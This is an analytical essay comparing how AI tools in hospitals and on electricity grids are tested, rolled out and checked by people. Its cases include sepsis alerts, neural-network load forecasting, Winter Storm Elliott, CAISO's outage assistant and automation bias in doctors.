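The FDA's clearance of Bayesian Health's sepsis tool is evidence against the AI Futures Project's claim that there were no good AI sepsis tools, but it is much weaker evidence that the tool improves patients' health. The company had to show that its device was "substantially equivalent" to a sepsis tool already on the market, and it did this with evidence of accuracy, not of better outcomes. FDA records show that the agency received the application in March 2025 and cleared the device nearly 14 months later.

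The summary the FDA published in 2026 covers 7,732 visits to four hospitals. The device flagged 79.4% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and correctly left 89.5% of other visits unflagged (its specificity). Before the study, the company had set a target that the low end of the margin of error for each figure exceed 80%. Specificity met the target, but sensitivity did not, with a low end of 74.2%. The FDA cleared the device anyway, based on the evidence as a whole.

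Only 11.7% of individual flags were correct. By visit, the figure was about 19%, so staff would assess roughly five flagged patients to find one with sepsis. That is fewer than the seven or eight at Michigan with Epic's version 2, but the two studies used different criteria for sepsis and for a correct alert.

Bayesian Health announced its product as the first cleared tool to flag sepsis before doctors suspect it. The accuracy figures do not show how often it does so. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after sepsis began, and the device's inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice. Similar inputs made version 1 of Epic's model look far better than it was. Bayesian Health could address this by publishing the device's accuracy before any sign of treatment, as independent researchers did for the Epic model.

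Given the trial evidence, it is more defensible to say that no AI sepsis tool has yet reduced deaths in a large randomised trial than to say there are "no good sepsis tools". MetroHealth's patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital, even with a mediocre model. Boussina and colleagues cite a small randomised trial of 142 patients in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths. But the best evidence that any sepsis alert saves lives comes from SCREEN, which used a three-sign rule that a nurse could apply with a watch and a blood pressure cuff. The large studies of advanced AI tools, TREWS and COMPOSER, were not randomised.

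### What delay costs

Advocates of faster adoption are right that waiting can kill people. The number of deaths depends on how well the tool works:

deaths from delay = eligible patients per year × absolute reduction in mortality × years of delay

The two San Diego departments treat about 2,900 sepsis patients a year, based on the rate COMPOSER's researchers recorded after its launch. If COMPOSER reduces mortality by 1.9 percentage points, about 55 more patients die each year without it (2,900 × 0.019). The study's margin of error gives a range of 9 to 102 deaths.

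The seven pooled randomised trials give a more cautious estimate. If 10.3% of patients die without an alert, as in San Diego before COMPOSER, the trials' central result implies that alerts lower mortality by about 1.5 percentage points, but the unfavourable end of their range implies that alerts raise it by about 1.6 points. The table shows what each assumption means for a health system of this size, including for a nine-month delay, the length of MetroHealth's silent run. A negative number means the delay prevents deaths.

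| True effect of the alert on mortality | Deaths from one year's delay | Deaths from nine months' delay | Deaths from two years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 points lower (COMPOSER estimate) | 55 | 41 | 110 |
| 1.5 points lower (pooled trials, central estimate) | 44 | 33 | 87 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 points higher (pooled trials, unfavourable end) | −46 | −35 | −93 |

If the alert has no effect, delaying it causes no deaths and spares nurses the work of answering it. If the alert is harmful, each month of delay prevents harm. The central estimate favours adopting an alert, so a hospital that waits for years without testing anything is probably making a mistake, but the evidence is too weak to call those 44 deaths a year a known result of delay.

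The same formula almost certainly gives far too high a figure for the whole country. Applying COMPOSER's 1.9-point reduction in mortality to all 1.7 million Americans who get sepsis each year would mean 32,300 deaths for each year of delay. Many of these patients are in hospitals that already use some kind of alert, so a new one could add only its improvement over the existing one. COMPOSER also had no significant effect on mortality at one of its two hospitals, and nobody knows which of them a typical American hospital resembles.

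The harm from delay also depends on how a hospital uses the time. No patient can benefit from the alert during a silent run, but half can during a randomised trial. Suppose the San Diego departments randomised their patients for four months. If the alert lowered mortality by 1.5 points, withholding it from half the patients would lead to about 7 more deaths. If it raised mortality by 1.6 points, the trial would cause about 8 deaths. Giving the alert to everyone would instead cause about 15 deaths in those four months, and 46 in each later year that nobody noticed the harm.

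Four months would probably be too short to detect effects this small, since MetroHealth's trial could not rule out chance as the cause of a difference of nearly four points. A hospital would have to run its trial for longer or combine its results with those of other hospitals. But if the alert works, each month of a randomised trial leads to half as many avoidable deaths as a month of silent running. The trial can also reveal the kind of benefit MetroHealth found and the kind of harm Yale may have found. A silent run is the safer way to find a broken data feed, such as the image-format error in Toronto. Once the silent run has done that, a hospital under pressure to move faster would do better to shorten it than to skip the randomised trial.

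## Why forecasting errors show quickly on the grid, except in rare weather

A grid operator can check yesterday's load forecast against yesterday's demand, whereas a hospital needs a trial to learn whether an alert helps. Utilities have used machine learning for these forecasts since the 1990s, and their success may be due more to this quick check than to caution. If so, their experience is weaker evidence for slow integration than it seems. A utility could adopt a new forecasting model quickly and still find most of its faults, and a slow rollout would help mainly with faults that rarely appear.

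### Why a forecast is easier to check than an alert

PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes how this large grid operator forecasts demand. Staff first forecast a day's demand six days ahead. Software then updates the forecast every hour as new weather forecasts and demand readings arrive. Staff have a new error to measure every hour, or 8,760 a year.

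Grid forecasting errors are also hard to dispute because meters record demand in megawatts (MW). In contrast, the measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham depended on which definition of sepsis the researchers chose.

Errors in load forecasts show quickly mainly because the forecasts barely change demand. People turn up the heating because they are cold, whatever the operator expected. A sepsis alert, by contrast, is meant to change treatment, and if the treatment prevents sepsis, a correct warning can look like a false alarm.

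Forecasts affect demand in emergencies. An operator that expects a shortage can call on "demand response", in which customers cut their use as agreed in advance. PJM corrects for this by adding the estimated reduction back to measured demand before comparing it with the forecast. On the evening of 23 December 2022, the estimated reduction was about 1,100 MW, less than 1% of demand. A hospital cannot make the same correction because it cannot measure the organ damage that a treatment prevented.

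### Average error and the size of a miss

Forecasters usually report the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For n hours or days it is:

MAPE = (100% ÷ n) × the sum of (|forecast − actual| ÷ actual)

The vertical bars ignore the sign of each error, so an overestimate does not cancel an underestimate. If demand is 100,000 MW in each of two hours and the forecasts are 98,000 and 104,000 MW, the errors are 2% and 4% and the MAPE is 3%. Grid operators usually aim for a MAPE of no more than 3%, according to S&P Global (2023).

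On a system with demand of 130,000 MW, roughly PJM's on a cold winter day, a 2% forecast error is 2,600 MW and an 8% error is 10,400 MW. Operators cover such errors with a margin of plants that they can start or turn up. On the morning of 23 December 2022, PJM believed it had about 158,000 MW of capacity for a forecast peak of 127,000 MW, a margin of 31,000 MW. An underestimate of 2,600 MW would use up about a twelfth of that margin, and one of 10,400 MW about a third. Operators keep synchronised reserve, the kind that responds fastest, mainly for sudden breakdowns, and the 1,667 MW that PJM had to hold that month was smaller than either error.

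A good average can hide a large error. If a forecaster is off by 2% on 29 days of a 30-day month and by 8% on the other day, the month's MAPE is 2.2%, well within the target. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas, or ERCOT (2023), charts its monthly MAPE against a goal. This is useful for spotting a model that is slowly getting worse, but much less useful for spotting one dangerous day. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for the Texas and federal energy regulators, told S&P Global that the average is "wholly inappropriate" for judging these forecasts because the size of the misses is what matters.

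### Neural networks at utilities since the 1990s

Early research already showed a gap between forecasting errors on an average day and on the worst day. *A generalized ANN-based model for short-term load forecasting*, a study of neural networks at two utilities, reports an average error of slightly more than 2% for forecasts a day ahead and a maximum of around 7%.

The best-known early tool was ANNSTLF, the Artificial Neural Network Short-Term Load Forecaster, which Southern Methodist University developed for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry. EPRI's *Hourly load forecasting using artificial neural networks*, published in 1995, reports errors of 2% to 4% for forecasts up to a week ahead. A utility trained the tool on its own records of hourly demand, temperature and humidity. Separate networks learned the weekly, daily and hourly patterns.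 The software combined their forecasts and kept adjusting the networks in response to its latest errors, which was possible only because the errors showed up so quickly.

Twenty utilities had installed ANNSTLF by 1995, and several were using it in live operation. *An adaptive modular artificial neural network hourly load forecaster and its implementation*, a paper by its developers, reports that ANNSTLF did better in live use than the utilities' other forecasting packages and remained accurate when the weather changed rapidly. The developers had an interest in reporting good results, but utilities could easily check them by having two packages forecast the next day's load and comparing both forecasts with that day's meter readings.

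Adoption was not especially slow. *ANNSTLF-Artificial Neural Network Short-Term Load Forecaster generation three* (Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and Maratukulam, 1998) reported that 35 utilities in the United States and Canada were using the tool by 1998, and described its acceptance as wide. *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks* (McMenamin and Monforte, 1998) said more modestly that utilities were "beginning" to use neural networks for day-ahead forecasts. To make the method less mysterious, it also explained that a neural network is a flexible nonlinear equation that an economist could fit with a standard technique, nonlinear least squares.

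Hippert, Pedreira and Souza (2001) were unconvinced by the many reports of success. Their review, *Neural networks for short-term load forecasting*, covered papers from 1991 to 1999 and questioned how the networks had been designed and tested. One concern was overfitting, in which a model with many adjustable weights learns the random noise in its training data as well as the real patterns. They also noted that forecasts with an error of about 10% are relatively easy to make. A new method must therefore be judged on differences of a few percentage points, and a careless test can easily get these wrong.

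Each utility could check its own daily errors, so it did not have to wait for academics to settle this. By October 2023, PJM routinely used neural networks. Its training slides for members (PJM, 2023) list regular retraining and "backcasts", in which staff rerun the models on past days. Frank Monforte, co-author of the 1998 paper, was by then director of forecasting at Itron, a software company. According to S&P Global, Itron's products forecast about 65% of peak demand across nine North American grid operators.

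### Reserve tools and their trials

Operators also use machine learning to decide how much reserve to hold, which depends on how wrong their forecasts might be. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) calculates a forecast uncertainty measure in megawatts. AEMO warns of a shortage when expected spare capacity falls below the larger of this measure and the loss from the largest likely breakdown.

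AEMO planned to start using the measure on 16 January 2018. The measure relied on a Bayesian belief network, a model that estimates probabilities from conditions such as temperature, expected sunshine and the current forecast error. AEMO's *New System to Go-Live* (2018) explains that in a trial before the launch, the network sometimes produced values that were far too large during extreme events, and its output jumped between half-hourly runs. AEMO postponed the launch and kept the system running off-line. It capped the values and limited how much they could change between runs, and the new guidelines took effect on 16 February.

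This parallel run was worthwhile because a month's delay kept AEMO from issuing erratic warnings in the middle of the Australian summer. But the caps only suppressed the bad values, and AEMO put off fixing the underlying problem until it could retrain the network after the summer. That July it was still considering several adjustments, according to AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2018), and a second version of the guidelines followed in December.

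In 2024 AEMO replaced the network with quantile regression, a method that directly estimates the level below which a chosen share of errors will fall. AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) compares the two models on data from 2023. They disagreed on 24 occasions, counting each day in each region separately. On those days the old model would have triggered shortage warnings for 87 half-hour periods and the new one for 11. AEMO considered the difference minor, partly because most of the disputed warnings were issued at least two days ahead.

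Fewer warnings are an improvement only if the missing ones would have been false, and that is harder to check than the error in a load forecast. Like a sepsis alert, a warning may prevent the outcome it predicted, because extra plants may run in response. The measure uses a 95% confidence level, so errors should exceed it only about once in 20 forecasts, and staff need many forecasts to tell whether it is right. Shell Energy and two industry groups complained that this level caused false alarms and asked for 50% instead. AEMO kept 95% pending a wider review. It retired the old model because of the risk of relying on an outside vendor's software, not because of poor accuracy.

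Belgium's grid operator, Elia, used to decide once a year how much reserve it needed. After a proof of concept, it gradually introduced a machine-learning method that calculates the need every day from the conditions expected the next day. This method was already in use when Elia's *Study on the daily prediction of non-contracted balancing energy bids* (2021) proposed another tool to predict how much spare capacity companies will offer without a contract. With good predictions, Elia could pay for less capacity in advance.

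Elia planned three steps for this tool, and Elia (2022) reported on the second, a study of its opportunities and risks. The third was a robustness check using data from after some planned changes to the balancing market, because a model trained on companies' behaviour under the old rules might fail under the new ones. Elia had intended to do this check in 2023 or 2024, two years after the changes, but had to reschedule it. Fast feedback is little help in judging how a model handles new conditions until those conditions occur.

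Other operators are at very different stages. In Britain, Evans, Kalair and colleagues built proof-of-concept models that recommend reserve levels from data such as wind forecasts (*Dynamic Reserve Setting*, 2022). Colpani (2026) reviewed current practice in Europe, Australia and North America and found methods ranging from fixed rules to recalculating the reserve for each scheduling interval.

### Winter Storm Elliott

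Just before Christmas 2022, a mass of Arctic air crossed much of the United States. Demand rose well above what several grid operators had forecast a day earlier. The table uses PJM's own figures and S&P Global's figures for ERCOT and MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest. The forecasts for MISO and ERCOT happened to be too low by the same number of megawatts.

| Operator and date | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Shortfall (MW) | Error |
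|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | 5,883 | 8.0% |
| MISO, 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | 5,883 | 5.6% |
| PJM, 23 December | 126,968 | 136,010 | 9,042 | 6.6% |
| PJM, 24 December | 121,723 | 131,113 | 9,390 | 7.2% |

The Southwest Power Pool, another operator, was 9% out, and the consultancy ScottMadden puts the underestimate at Duke Energy Carolinas at around 10%.

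PJM had trained its models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which included nothing as cold. In some areas the temperature fell by 29°F in 12 hours, beating the previous record of 22°F, set in 2014. PJM called the fall the most drastic in at least ten years. If such a fall happens in one year in ten, a three-year window has about a 27% chance of containing one (1 − 0.9³). The date made a good match even less likely, because Christmas Eve had not been a Saturday since 2016.

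Other operators' experience supports this explanation. S&P Global quotes a MISO spokesperson as saying that no December day in MISO's historical data came close to the temperatures expected for 23 December. New England's operator forecast its peak almost exactly. Its spokesperson could not give a definite reason, but suggested that the region relies less on electric heating and that temperatures there were closer to normal, so the operator's software had more comparable days to learn from.

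PJM's staff did adjust the models' output. On 22 December they raised the next day's forecast from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW, but the increase was far too small. Early on 23 December, before the worst of the cold arrived, demand was running below the forecast. This misled the team into concluding that the holiday was reducing demand and would do so again the next day. They lowered their forecast for 24 December by about 2,300 MW from the preliminary 124,000 MW. At 5:45 a.m. on 23 December, the forecast for 8:00 a.m. the next day was 8.62% too low, according to figures from Sotkiewicz, an outside analyst.

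PJM's staff had also come to expect the opposite error, because they had tended to overestimate demand at Christmas. In recent years PJM had changed its procedures to correct for that. Frequent scoring had improved forecasts for ordinary holidays but had given staff no practice with a holiday in extreme cold.

Plant outages contributed more to the emergency than the forecast error did. About 47,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable on the morning of 24 December, five times the forecast error. PJM had planned to have about 155,700 MW of capacity, which would have covered the actual peak with some 24,000 MW to spare if the plants had worked. PJM avoided cutting off its own customers, but it reduced exports while neighbouring utilities were cutting off their customers.

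The plant failures also show that errors can persist when nobody tests for them. PJM relied on what owners reported about their plants, and for 92% of the forced outages it got less than an hour's notice or heard only afterwards. Of the generating units that had not run in the previous four weeks, 70.5% had a forced outage. Companies that manage demand response had promised a cut of 4,336 MW on 23 December, about four times what PJM received. Operators can check a load forecast every day, but they may learn only in an emergency whether an idle plant will start or a factory will cut its power use.

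### A software update in Texas

ERCOT's forecasts had a more ordinary fault during the same storm. On 6 December it had started using an update to its main forecasting software, made by Itron. The new version applied holidays differently, so ERCOT's models subtracted the usual fall in holiday demand twice. As the storm approached, staff saw that the forecasts for 23 and 24 December were obviously too low and switched to backup models from another vendor, ERCOT (2023) reported. The backup models were less sophisticated, so their forecasts were also too low, though by less. Texas still had ample reserves. Its fast-responding capacity never fell below 4,052 MW, and ERCOT declares an emergency only below 2,300 MW.

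Monforte told S&P Global that this "was not an issue with the software", and that ERCOT had not had a chance to test the enhancements thoroughly. Both accounts suggest that ERCOT tested too little before it switched over. If it had run the new version on data from the previous Christmas, it would probably have found the double subtraction quickly.

Staff found the fault little more than two weeks after the update, far sooner than anyone exposed the Epic model's faults. Fast feedback worked well here, but the timing was also somewhat lucky. If ERCOT had installed the update in January, the next major holiday might have been months away, and daily scores would have looked normal until then.

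The rollback was also only partly successful. A backup protects an operator if it fails under different conditions from the main model, but here both were inaccurate in the same weather. Operators across the country used different combinations of in-house models and software from several vendors, but they all underestimated demand in the same storm because their forecasts relied on past weather. They would have made the same error even if they had adopted their forecasters years apart.

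### What PJM changed, and later winters

PJM published its analysis in July 2023 and marked all its recommendations as complete by the end of 2024, two years after the storm. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2025), its forecasters now run a second model, borrowed from the planning department, alongside their own. The planning model uses a different method and a longer history. Running both models is better than training the main one on more years, because old data can mislead as rooftop solar panels and data centres keep changing how demand responds to the weather.

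PJM also extended its weather forecasts from seven days to 15, reviewed its staffing, commissioned an independent evaluation and set up a procedure for spotting days when extreme weather could cause a large error. It revised its conditions for holding extra reserve. This change may be the most useful, since it protects customers even when nobody can improve the forecast.

Power plants failed much less in the next big freeze, in January 2024. Forced outages peaked at 16,119 MW, compared with as much as 46,000 MW during Elliott, according to PA Environment Daily (2024). The drop is weak evidence about the forecasting models, but it shows that an operator can reduce the harm from a bad forecast by having more working plants.

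In late January 2026 PJM faced another long cold spell. It warned that demand might exceed 130,000 MW for seven days in a row, as the Washington Examiner's *Grid operator scrambles to prevent blackouts from record demand in winter storm* reported. This time its day-ahead forecasts were consistently much too high, according to Enverus, which sells a competing forecast and says its own was closer. Demand peaked at about 139,000 MW.

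During a freeze, overestimating demand is safer than underestimating it, and ERCOT tends to forecast high on purpose. PJM may therefore have been sensibly cautious, or it may have overcorrected for Elliott, as it apparently had for its earlier holiday overestimates. MAPE doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it counts overestimates and underestimates equally. Rare weather can also reduce demand. In summer 2023, wildfire smoke cooled parts of PJM's region, and demand was at times more than 3% below expectations, according to *Impacts from Smoke on Solar Generation and Load in PJM Interconnection's RTO*.

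A newer idea is to take a large model already trained on data from many sources and adapt it to a particular grid. Stewart and colleagues describe this as a proposal for probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of possible demand instead of a single figure. The approach could help with rare weather if the training data included cold spells in other regions. But it would make tests on old records less trustworthy. If the training data included demand during Elliott, an accurate forecast of Elliott would be little evidence that the model could predict demand in a new storm, and an operator would have to wait for the next extreme storm to find out. Stewart and colleagues also warn that poor implementations will harm early adopters.

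### The missing record of failures

Operators have published few accounts of forecasting tools that they rejected or withdrew. ERCOT's temporary switch to its backup models is one of the clearest. AEMO postponed a launch and later retired a model, but it fixed the fault that delayed the launch and had no serious complaint about the retired model's accuracy. It documented both decisions partly because Australian rules require it to publish its guidelines and consult on them.

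Most utilities have no such duty when they try a forecaster and then drop it. In 1995 ANNSTLF was installed at 20 utilities but in live use at only "several". Some of the rest may still have been testing it, and others may have decided against it. The difference matters for judging staged adoption, because a utility that tested the tool and rejected it would be an example of the checks working.

Hospitals may look worse than the grid partly because outside researchers have examined their tools more closely, while much of the public information about grid tools comes from operators, vendors and developers. Nobody can say what share of faults utilities caught before live use, or whether slow adopters caught more than fast ones, without a count of the tools utilities tried. The public cases show that staff can find a common fault within days or weeks, but also that operators with decades of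 experience with neural networks were still unprepared for a freeze at Christmas.

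## Whether a human with the final say catches errors

PJM's staff adjusted their forecasts during Winter Storm Elliott, improving one day's and making the next day's worse. Hospitals and grid operators both rely on human judgement as the last check on a tool's advice. PJM's managers and many doctors regard it as essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people who must approve every action really check. Experiments with doctors mostly support their doubt, at least when the reviewer has little information besides the tool's output.

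### California's outage assistant

The best-documented AI assistant in a grid control room is Genie, which the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) uses to review outages. Most are planned, such as when the owner of a power line or plant asks to take it out of service for maintenance. CAISO handles these requests for its own grid and, as "reliability coordinator", for much of the western United States. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, two CAISO managers, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, compare the work to airport security, because staff must verify every entry and a single error can have serious consequences.

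Genie's developer, Open Access Technology International (OATI), first interviewed more than 200 CAISO staff over several months, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. OATI's engineers then wrote artificial test cases, and by July 2025 grid operators were testing each of four components separately, which makes it easier to trace a wrong answer to its source. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 year in review* still calls the project a pilot, while Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes it as in live use in 2026. Khuhro is an OATI executive with a product to sell, but the figures come from a conference talk by CAISO's Gopinathan.

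On a typical day, the work goes like this:

1. Owners submit more than 500 new requests for generating plants and 200 for transmission equipment.
2. Overnight, Genie analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. It checks how each outage appears in the grid model and how it might affect the market, compares it with similar past requests, and searches the free-text notes for important terms.
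3. Genie compiles a report that flags anomalies and shows the evidence for them.
4. Reviewers read the report when they start work. They can also put questions to a chatbot, which looks up operating procedures and past requests and cites them.
5. The reviewers decide what to do about each request. Genie keeps watching the most critical outages and alerts staff if conditions change.

The citations are a safeguard because a reviewer who doubts an answer can open the cited procedure and read it. A lookup that once took minutes now takes seconds. But the reviewer cannot tell from a citation whether the software overlooked a more relevant document. Yuriy Yuzifovich of GlobalLogic, a technology company that sells a rival approach, told the columnist Knuckey (*AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid*, 2026) that such a system usually gets the answer right, but "when it doesn't, you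 don't know when".

Reviewers are much better placed to catch a false flag than a missed fault, because someone looks at each request Genie flags and can dismiss the flag if the request is sound, while nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look at a faulty request that Genie passes. When an audience member asked how to test for missed events, the conference panel recommended comparing AI output with classical methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. People can provide that defence only if they still examine requests that Genie has not flagged.

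Examining all of them would use up the time that Genie is supposed to save. CAISO's reviews take about 40 hours of staff time across several teams for each day of outages, or roughly three and a half minutes for each of 700 requests. Knuckey argues more generally that the efficiency argument fails if a person has to verify every output.

Reviewers could find out what Genie misses with less work by checking requests at random. Suppose that 20 of each night's 500 requests contain a serious error and Genie flags 18 of them. Reviewers who look only at the flags would let the other two through every night and never learn of it. If they also checked 50 random unflagged requests a night, they would find an error about every five days. After a month, they would have a rough idea of how many errors Genie was missing, and the checks would take less than three hours a day.

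Latitude Media reports that CAISO chose review time as its first measure of success, and the results Khuhro gives are mostly about speed. Khuhro does not say what share of faulty requests Genie misses, so we cannot tell whether the reviewers are catching its errors or it rarely makes any.

### Advice in an emergency

An outage reviewer has hours or days to question a doubtful request, but other developers want to help operators in situations that leave only minutes to decide. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) predicts that machine learning will support faster and better-informed decisions "during critical moments". Kroposki, of the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, similarly says the need is greatest during abnormal and emergency operation.

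The laboratory's eGridGPT combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that follows the state of the real grid. One intended use is sorting 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Nobody can read and assess alarms at that rate, so a filter is useful. The team also wants to run 1,000 simulated scenarios in half an hour.

In a demonstration of its alarm tool, eGridGPT summarises what has gone wrong and proposes a series of actions, each of which the operator accepts or refuses. One is to re-run the power flow calculation because lines are overloading, and another is to change generator output because the frequency is falling. An unnecessary simulation does little harm, but an unnecessary change to generation can make an emergency worse. An operator who has got used to answering "yes" to the harmless prompts may give the dangerous ones too little thought.

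The digital twin can help here because it tests a proposal against the laws of physics instead of relying on the language model to assess it. But the twin is only partly independent of the model. If both receive the same out-of-date measurement, the simulation may confirm bad advice. Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory told the conference panel that stale or poorly managed data can lead to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures.

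The team developing eGridGPT acknowledges several obstacles in *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026): extreme cases the AI has not been trained on, a shortage of training data because utilities keep theirs confidential, and the question of how AI fits with the certification that human operators need. The first is especially serious for human review, because an operator is also likely to have little experience of extreme cases.

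European researchers have tried to design AI systems around the operator's limited attention. *Learning to run a Power Network with Trust* (2022), by Antoine Marot of the French grid operator RTE and colleagues, describes a competition in which AI agents managed a simulated grid and had to warn a human in advance when they had low confidence in their own actions. Each warning used part of an "attention budget", so an agent could not warn about everything. The EU-funded project AI4REALNET, which began in 2023, is studying AI advice to operators of electricity grids, railways and air traffic.

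This is a sensible way to use scarce attention, but it works only if the agent's confidence is low when it is wrong. A model trained on the wrong target can have high confidence in wrong answers, and its operator would get no warning.

### DeepMind and Britain's National Grid

In March 2017, Google's AI company DeepMind was in talks with National Grid, which then balanced Britain's electricity system. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, hoped AI could cut the country's energy use by 10%. Environment+Energy Leader's *DeepMind and National Grid in Talks to Use AI* (2017) reports that the companies wanted to predict demand more accurately and balance the system more efficiently. DeepMind said the talks were at the "very earliest stages", with no concrete proposals, according to ITPro's *DeepMind discusses AI with the National Grid*.

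By 2019 the talks had ended without a deployment. Neither company has publicly explained why in any detail. National Grid may have had doubts about safety, or the two may have disagreed about money or access to data. There is no sign that the operators ever had a finished tool to test, so this does not count as a case of cautious operators rejecting an unsafe tool.

Work on the idea continued. In August 2021, National Grid ESO (2021), the part of the company that ran the control room, announced a project on short-term solar forecasts with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit co-founded by former DeepMind researcher Jack Kelly. National Grid ESO's successor, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), is now working with Tapestry, which, like DeepMind, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes a "Grand Optimiser" to improve the instructions that the control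 room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. The planned outputs are a system design, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the screens. Nine years after the DeepMind talks became public, Britain's most ambitious plan for AI in the control room is still at the design stage, so operators have no advice from it to accept or reject.

### The alarms that stopped in 2003

The Northeast blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows what can happen when operators depend on a tool that fails without their knowledge. The tool was an ordinary alarm system, with no AI, in the Ohio control room of the utility FirstEnergy. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout described the sequence of events in its 2004 final report.

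Shortly after 2:14 p.m., a software fault stopped the alarms. The operators' screens showed no new alarms, just as they would have if the grid were healthy. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected without setting off an alarm.

People outside the control room did notice trouble. A neighbouring utility called at 2:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and other calls followed. FirstEnergy's operators gave these reports too little weight because they found nothing on their own system to match them. This is automation bias even though the system had given no advice, because the operators treated its lack of warnings as evidence that nothing was wrong.

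FirstEnergy's computer staff also had a warning, an automatic page reporting that the server running the alarms had failed. They restarted the server but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again. The operators did not realise that something was badly wrong with their computers until about 3:42, nearly an hour and a half after the alarms had stopped. The task force concluded that by then they could probably have prevented the blackout only by quickly cutting off a large block of customers around Cleveland and Akron.

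MISO, which oversaw reliability in the region, was supposed to provide a backup with its own software for estimating the state of the grid. That software was down for much of the afternoon, partly because an engineer fixed a data problem but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. Two organisations each had a tool and staff to monitor it, and both tools failed on the same day.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory standards for the grid, now requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to have a monitor that notifies the control room when the alarm processor fails. This requirement, part of standard TOP-010-1(i), took effect in 2018, almost 15 years after the blackout.

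A monitor of this kind can detect that a program has stopped, but not that an AI assistant still running has begun to miss faults it used to catch, perhaps because somebody has updated the language model or changed the format of a form. To detect that, operators would need to test the assistant with known faults. Airport security, to which the CAISO managers compare their work, already does something similar. Software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners spot them. CAISO could add a few faulty requests to each night's batch, as long as it removed them before anyone acted on them. Staff would know the next morning if Genie had missed them.

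### Doctors who receive wrong advice

FirstEnergy's operators had no signal from their tool, but doctors in experiments have done badly even when they could see a tool's wrong answer next to the patient's details.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician judged some cases alone and six with advice from an AI model. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

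| Advice the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Ordinary AI model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary AI model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased AI model | 61.7% |
| Biased AI model with explanation | 63.9% |

The biased advice did far more harm than the ordinary advice did good. The explanations were heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. When the model was biased, the heat maps marked areas that had nothing to do with the disease, so an attentive clinician could have seen that something was wrong. But the heat maps made no significant difference to the harm. Two thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this systematic way.

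This is a warning for any institution that relies on "showing the evidence". But a heat map is weaker evidence than the documents Genie cites, because a doctor cannot look up whether it is right. The study was also artificial, since nobody could examine the patient or order another test, and a wrong answer would harm no one. Half of the AI advice came from a biased model, far more than a hospital would tolerate for long. That could make the results too pessimistic, but it could also make them too optimistic, because people have more reason to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

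Experience only partly protects people from following an AI system's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

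Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice contained no planted errors. Both groups had 75 minutes for the six cases, which is more than many hospital doctors could spare.

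Most of the Epic sepsis model's alerts at Michigan were false, so a nurse there may dismiss a correct one. When a diagnostic assistant is right 95% of the time, people get used to accepting its answers and may accept a wrong one. A useful check requires them to judge the particular patient, but in both cases they respond to the tool's general reputation.

### What happens when the tool is switched off

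Rolling back a tool depends on people still being able to do the work without it. A study of colonoscopy suggests this ability can fade within months. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious tissue on the video as the doctor watches. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

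In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others. They compared examinations without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those without AI in the three months after.

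The detection rate in these unassisted examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). If the earlier rate had continued, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

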